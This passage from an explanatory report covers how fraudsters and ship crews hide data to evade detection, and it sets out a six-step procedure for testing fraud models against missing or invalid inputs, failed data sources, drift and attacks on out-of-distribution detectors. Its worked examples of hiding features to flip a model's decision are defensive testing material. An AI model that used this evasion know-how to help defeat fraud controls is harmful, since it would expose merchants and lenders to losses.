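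The researchers then compared deliberate shutdowns in shark habitats with the shark catches countries reported. The two usually matched, but seven areas had many hidden vessels and low reported catches. Mexican vessels accounted for 90% of the hidden overlap with sharks in these areas, yet Mexico had reported only four sharks. Welch and colleagues estimated that 30,000 to 48,000 sharks might be missing from the reports, but said this was probably too high because crews also switch off for reasons unrelated to fishing.

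*Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (2023) uses a neural network trained without labelled shutdowns. The paper argues that a person looking at a single ship's track can rarely tell an intentional shutdown from ordinary lost messages.

Radar satellites provide a second source because they can detect ships that aren't transmitting. ESA's *Map reveals untracked fishing vessels around Sicily and Tunisia* (2024) reports that about 75% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking systems. The law doesn't require all boats to transmit, so the crews hadn't necessarily switched anything off. Radar has trouble detecting small boats and covers the sea less often than AIS, according to Space Daily.

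Some ships send false positions to avoid leaving a gap in their tracking data. FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, describes a Russian tanker that transmitted positions about 800 km apart on August 27, 2026. A check for impossible movements can catch this, but a rule that flags missing signals can't.

### What to do before the cause is known

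A merchant can't wait for a full investigation before deciding what to do with the next payment. It can choose a response that works reasonably well whether the cause is benign drift or deliberate manipulation, such as asking for more evidence.

The merchant should also stop any automatic retraining on the affected data, in case fraudsters are responsible. Retraining may be wrong even if the cause is innocent, since Oda notes that it wastes labels and can make a model's probabilities less accurate when only P(x) has changed. Engineers should save the original inputs, error codes and software versions before they fix anything, because the repair may destroy the evidence.

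Checking a small random sample is faster than waiting for disputes. On the day when 1,000 payments have no failed-payment count, staff could contact the cardholders for 60 of them, chosen at random. If all 60 confirm their payments, the merchant can be about 95% confident that less than 5% of the 1,000 are fraudulent, because 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. If 15 deny making the payment, the merchant should tighten its checks at once, whether or not the gaps were deliberate.

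Accusing someone requires much stronger evidence than asking for another check. A 23% chance of attack means that 77% of the people affected are honest. Chang and colleagues warn that false accusations can be especially harmful to people with little ability to defend themselves. They recommend a trial period in which a detection system makes judgements but nobody acts on them. In *Keeping fishing vessels visible* (2025), the environmental group Oceana identified 464 Spanish fishing vessels with repeated or long gaps in 2024. It checked 50 of the most extreme cases by hand in two databases before asking the Spanish authorities to investigate.

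Rules can also make the motive less important. Since 2024, captains of EU fishing vessels have had to notify the authorities when they switch off AIS. If the authorities can show that a captain switched it off without telling them, they don't need to prove what the captain was hiding. Similarly, a merchant can require business customers who connect their own software to give a reason for every missing value. Fraudsters could invent a reason, so the merchant should check it against its own server logs where possible.

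## How to test a system for these weaknesses

An operator can look for these weaknesses by removing and distorting inputs and recording what the system decides. Few companies seem to do this. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 people who build models or prepare data for companies. Almost none had attacked their own models before release, and none monitored them for attacks afterwards. It was also unclear whether the data scientists or the security team were responsible for this work. The researchers recruited people through a freelancing website, so specialised fraud teams may do better.

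The table sets out a procedure in six steps.

| Step | Input | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the features | Data definitions, code and the trained model | Share of features with a known controller and a tested response to absence | 100%, with no code that has two meanings |
| 2. Remove features | Confirmed frauds that the model blocks | Share that become approvals after some removal | 0%, or a loss agreed in advance |
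| 3. Send bad values | Valid cases with one or two fields altered | Invalid cases scored without a warning | None |
| 4. Switch off data sources | A recorded day of traffic in a test copy | Cost of the changed decisions, and gaps with no recorded reason | Cost within an agreed limit, no unexplained gaps |
| 5. Attack the OOD detector | Frauds that it flags and ordinary cases that it accepts | Share of frauds that get past both detector and model, and decoys needed to fill the review queue | Under 5% of frauds, and more decoys than the operator's other limits let in |
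| 6. Replay past drift | Months of old data with simulated attacks added | Loss before the first alert, and false alarms | Both within agreed limits |

The right limits depend on how much mistakes would harm the operator. The operator should set the limits before testing, because it is tempting to relax them after seeing the results.

### Listing the features

Documentation alone isn't enough for the list, since AWS's own pages seem to disagree about what a missing value becomes. The tester should send requests that lack one feature at a time and log the row that reaches the model. For tree models, the tester should also print the default direction of each split. Part of a merchant's list might look like this:

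| Feature | Who can make it disappear | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| New device | The buyer, by blocking the script | 0.1 |
| Failed payments | The buyer, by opening a new account | 0.4 |
| Distance from IP address to billing postcode | The buyer, with an invalid postcode, or an outsider who disrupts the IP lookup | A placeholder |
| CVC check | The buyer, by leaving the field empty, or the bank, by not answering | "Not provided" or "unavailable" |

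The system fails this step if one code has two meanings, such as 0 for both "no failed payments" and "lookup failed". The list should also show which features disappear together. If eight features come from one script, a buyer can remove all eight by changing one browser setting.

### Removing features from rejected cases

For each fraud that the model blocks, the tester removes every set of up to k features that the user controls, lets the software fill the gaps as usual, and scores the result. With 20 features and k = 3, the number of versions per case is:

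20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350

Ten thousand blocked payments would need 13.5 million scores, which is manageable for most models that use tables.

The fraud model has two features, so it needs only three incomplete versions. The merchant blocks every payment that scores above 0.5, and the fraudster has a new device and five failed payments. The last column shows the scores after the merchant adds a missingness indicator for failed payments, with the weight of 1.6 calculated earlier.

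| What the fraudster hides | Original model | With the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Device | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Failed payments | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The original model fails with k = 1 because hiding the failed payments is enough. The model with the indicator passes with k = 1 but fails with k = 2. A merchant that tested only single features would therefore think it had fixed the problem.

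Features that disappear together should count as one removal. If eight of the 20 features come from the same script, a test that removes at most three features (k = 3) never covers a buyer who blocks that script. Counting the script's features as one unit covers that buyer and leaves 13 units, so each case needs only 377 versions.

Testing every subset of 20 features would take about a million scores per case. A linear model with fixed fills needs no search, as shown earlier. For other models, the tester can remove whichever feature lowers the score most, then repeat. With 20 features and k = 3, this takes 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 scores. This method can miss two features that matter only when both are removed, so finding nothing doesn't prove the model is safe.

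A truthful classifier passes this test by design, since hiding a value never helps the person who hides it. Other systems can pass by asking for more evidence instead of approving the incomplete payment. The tester should also remove values from honest payments and count how many the model then blocks. Otherwise, a merchant could pass by rejecting every payment with a missing value.

### Why random deletion understates the risk

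The usual robustness test deletes values at random and reports how much accuracy falls. Suppose it deletes each value with 15% probability. The original fraud model then approves the fraudster's payment 15% of the time. The model with the indicator approves it only when both values are missing, which happens 2.25% of the time. A fraudster who chooses which values to hide succeeds every time against either model.

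The drop in accuracy looks even smaller. If 1% of payments are frauds like this one and decisions on honest payments don't change, random deletion lowers the original model's accuracy by 0.15 percentage points. More features make it harder to find by chance a combination whose deletion gets a fraud approved. If only one set of three features out of 20 works, a test that deletes three at random finds it once in 1,140 attempts on average.

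A debugging notebook by Hall (2019) shows the difference on real data. Hall trained XGBoost to predict defaults among 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The most important feature was the latest repayment status. For one customer who was two months late and later defaulted, the model predicted a default probability of 0.595, which fell to 0.151 when Hall blanked the repayment status. The model treated a blank exactly like −2, the lowest repayment status in the data, even though the training data had no missing values.

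Hall also scored a million rows of random numbers, once with 15% of the values blank and once with none. The blanks tended to raise low and high predictions and reduce those in the middle. The test showed that missing values changed the model's predictions, but not how much a risky customer could gain by hiding one particular value.

The lowest prediction, about 0.001, was for a row with all six repayment statuses blank. Deleting 15% of values at random would produce only about 11 such rows in a million. Another of the three lowest predictions was for a row whose only visible repayment status was a delay of more than five months.

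The random rows also covered fewer situations than they would have if each feature had been drawn independently. Hall's code restarts the random number generator before each column, so all the features in a row are equally far up their ranges. For example, no row combines a high credit limit with prompt repayment.

Hall proposes two ways of injecting missing values as a remedy. One is to blank some values during training so that the model depends less on any one feature. This should at least stop the model from treating a blank as the best possible status, because blanks would then come from all kinds of customers, 22% of whom defaulted. But a customer who hid a two-month delay would still look safer than they were.

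The other remedy is to blank values in records that contain a suspicious combination while the model is in use. That could backfire in this model because blanking the repayment status lowers the predicted risk. An operator who tries either remedy should repeat the removal test afterwards.

### Sending values the model has never seen

The tester alters valid cases one or two fields at a time. For single fields, the tester tries values at the ends of the legal range, just outside it and far outside it. The tester also tries the common sentinels 0, −1 and −999, an empty string, text in place of a number, and a category that doesn't exist. Next, the tester gives pairs of fields contradictory values, such as a purchase older than the account. The tester should also send requests slightly over the system's size limit.

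Hall's notebook includes a search of this kind. It tried 10,000 combinations of four features for the customer who was two months late, with values up to 10% beyond the range of the data. The lowest predicted default probability was 0.027. One record that produced it had a payment of about 634,000 Taiwan dollars on a card with a limit of 40,000. A rule that compares payments with credit limits would catch this. Blanking the repayment status lowered the predicted risk less, but the altered record would pass the same rule.

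The system fails the test if it scores an invalid record without a warning, or if an invalid value gets the sender a better decision than the true value would. Some wrong values are valid on their own, as when the $900 order arrives as 900 cents. To find these, the tester has to send the same order through every app and compare the amounts that reach the model.

Data-validation tools automate many of these checks. TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source library from Google, drafts a schema from a dataset for developers to correct. It then reports missing features, wrong types and unknown categories in new data, and can compare live data with training data. Great Expectations, another open-source tool, lets developers write rules such as "this column is never empty".

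These tools can tolerate some violations, so that a few accidental gaps don't stop the system. If a rule passes as long as 95% of rows comply, 1,000 of a merchant's 20,000 daily payments can arrive without the value, and all of them could be fraudulent. Operators also often run the tools on batches of stored data, so a warning may arrive after the payments have gone through. The code that handles each payment needs its own copy of the most important rules.

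### Switching off data sources

The tester replays a recorded day of traffic through a test copy of the system and makes one data source fail at a time. Each source should fail in four ways, because software may handle a refused connection, a slow answer, an empty answer and an outdated answer differently. With eight sources, this takes 32 runs. Testing every pair of sources with one kind of failure adds 28.

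Comparing each run with a normal one shows what the failure costs. Suppose losing the IP lookup lets through 30 more frauds a day and blocks 500 more honest customers. At the earlier costs of $200 per fraud and $8 per blocked customer, the daily loss is $6,000 + $4,000 = $10,000. But the recorded traffic doesn't include fraudsters who know about the failure, so the tester should add some. If they made 100 extra fraud attempts a day and all got through, the daily loss would triple to $30,000.

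The system also fails the test if its log doesn't record why a value or score was missing. The tester should check that any backup still works when the source is off.

### Attacking the detector

The tester should know everything about the OOD detector, including its threshold and any noise or altered copies it uses. Mink and colleagues note that defences supported by experiments rather than proofs have failed against attackers who took the defences into account.

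The tester starts with frauds that the detector flags and looks for changes that both get them past the detector and make the model approve them. An attack that does only one of these is harmless. The tester should try several balances between the two aims, because Kalita and Singh's most one-sided attack fooled the detector but rarely the model. For tabular data, the easiest change to try first is leaving fields blank, followed by filling them with values copied from real customers.

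In a second attack, the tester turns ordinary payments into false alarms and counts how many it takes to fill the review queue. If the merchant in the earlier example doesn't limit cases from one source, 31 such payments fill its queue.

An attack may fail because the detector is strong or because the attack is weak. The tester can check the attack by removing all limits on the changes it can make. It could then replace the whole payment with a copy of an honest one, so if it still fails, the attack itself is faulty. The tester should report results at the threshold the operator uses, because AUROC averages over many thresholds that the operator doesn't use.

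### Replaying past drift

Drift monitors need to be tested on data that contain real changes, because an attack is easier to hide when the data are already changing. The tester takes several months of old data, including events such as a new app version or the December rush. Running the monitor on the unaltered data shows how often it raises false alarms. The tester then adds a small share of simulated attacks that start on different dates and grow at different speeds.

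In the earlier example, 2% of 20,000 daily payments normally lacked the failed-payment count, and an alert set at 3% would catch 600 extra frauds on the first day. If the fraudsters instead start with 50 payments and add 20 more each day, the alert goes off on the ninth day, after 1,170 frauds. If they stay at 200 a day, it never goes off. The tester should therefore calculate how much money the merchant loses before the alert, as well as the time to detection.

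### Which tests are worth the cost?

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies don't currently need models designed to withstand attacks. These models cost more to train and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Many attacks are unlikely, and measures outside the model can stop others more cheaply.

Their calculation compares an ordinary model with accuracy A to a robust one with accuracy A − z, when a share p of all cases are attacks. It assumes that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the robust one is wrong about attacks only as often as about other cases. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models are equally good when:

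z = A × p

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks occur in 1% of cases, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. This threshold doesn't account for training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for the robust model.

The result is very different if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. If c_a is the cost of a successful attack and c_n the cost of an ordinary mistake, the same assumptions give:

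z = (c_a × p × A) / (c_n × (1 − p) + c_a × p)

With the merchant's costs of $200 and $8, z is about 19 percentage points, so a robust model would be worthwhile even with an accuracy of 76%. This calculation overstates the robust model's benefit, since some attacks fail against ordinary models too, but it shows that the objection depends heavily on the costs. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this and make exceptions for banks and other financial institutions, governments, and companies that supply models to others.

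They also rate attacks by how realistic they are for an average company. They consider poisoning unrealistic, attacks that require full knowledge of the model impractical, and evasion with limited knowledge realistic. These ratings are their own judgement rather than measured rates. In one of the eight widely cited cases they review, criminals in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to fool a tax office's face recognition system and obtained $77 million. They suggest fixing this with fingerprints or in-person registration rather than a better model.

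Mink and colleagues consider the threat more immediate, noting that attackers have already poisoned a malware detection system and fooled face recognition at the Chinese payments company Ant Group. The two papers partly disagree about what counts as an attack. Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied only on human effort, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages. This exclusion makes sense when deciding whether to build a robust model, but it also leaves out people who skip a field on a form. Raff and colleagues also argue that attackers prefer the easiest method, which is a good reason to test for missing values first.

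For the merchant, this reasoning suggests the following order. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Priority | Test | Likelihood of the problem | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the features | Needed for all the other tests | Low |
| 2 | Remove features | High, since an attacker only has to leave something out | Low, mostly computing time |
| 3 | Send bad values | High, since accidents cause them too | Low |
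| 4 | Switch off data sources | High for accidents, lower for sabotage | Medium, since it needs a test copy |
| 5 | Replay past drift | Medium | Medium, since it needs old data and outcomes |
| 6 | Attack the OOD detector | Low for attackers with full knowledge | High, since it needs specialists |

The merchant can estimate p instead of guessing it. Raff and colleagues recommend that every operator investigate a random sample of the model's decisions. If the merchant investigates 299 randomly chosen payments and finds no attack, it can be 95% confident that p is below 1%, by the same calculation as for the 60 cardholders. The merchant should repeat the check, because fraudsters may discover a weakness later.

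They also recommend signing each training record cryptographically, together with its label. A single signature over the whole record protects against some planted gaps too, because deleting a value later makes the signature invalid. If each value were signed separately, deleting one would leave the other signatures valid. The whole-record signature doesn't help if the supplier deletes the value before signing.

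### What the law and standards ask for

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the law classifies as high-risk to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. The systems must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their vulnerabilities, with measures against poisoning and evasion where appropriate. If the systems keep learning in use, their developers must limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The article does not specify a test procedure or a pass mark.

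A 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for systems covered by EU product safety laws. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay is partly meant to ensure that companies have the necessary standards and guidelines first. For most systems already in use on those dates, the duties apply only once the design changes significantly.

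The merchant's fraud model is probably exempt. Annex III, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but excludes those that detect financial fraud. Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services* interprets this exception as covering systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. The exception doesn't cover all fraud checks. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that flags possibly fraudulent applications for public benefits.

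Article 15 covers a lender's credit model but doesn't clearly address applicants who withhold information. An applicant who leaves an optional field blank is using the form as intended, so they may not count as an unauthorised third party. The requirement on errors and inconsistencies could still apply.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues intend it as a common language for later standards and practical guides, and it imposes no requirements.

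Testers can use these categories to record what a result covers. The removal test, for example, covers evasion by someone who can hide certain features and knows how the model will respond. A model that passes may still have learned from poisoned data, and none of the six steps tests for that directly. For planted gaps, the operator needs the separate check of sampled blanks described earlier.
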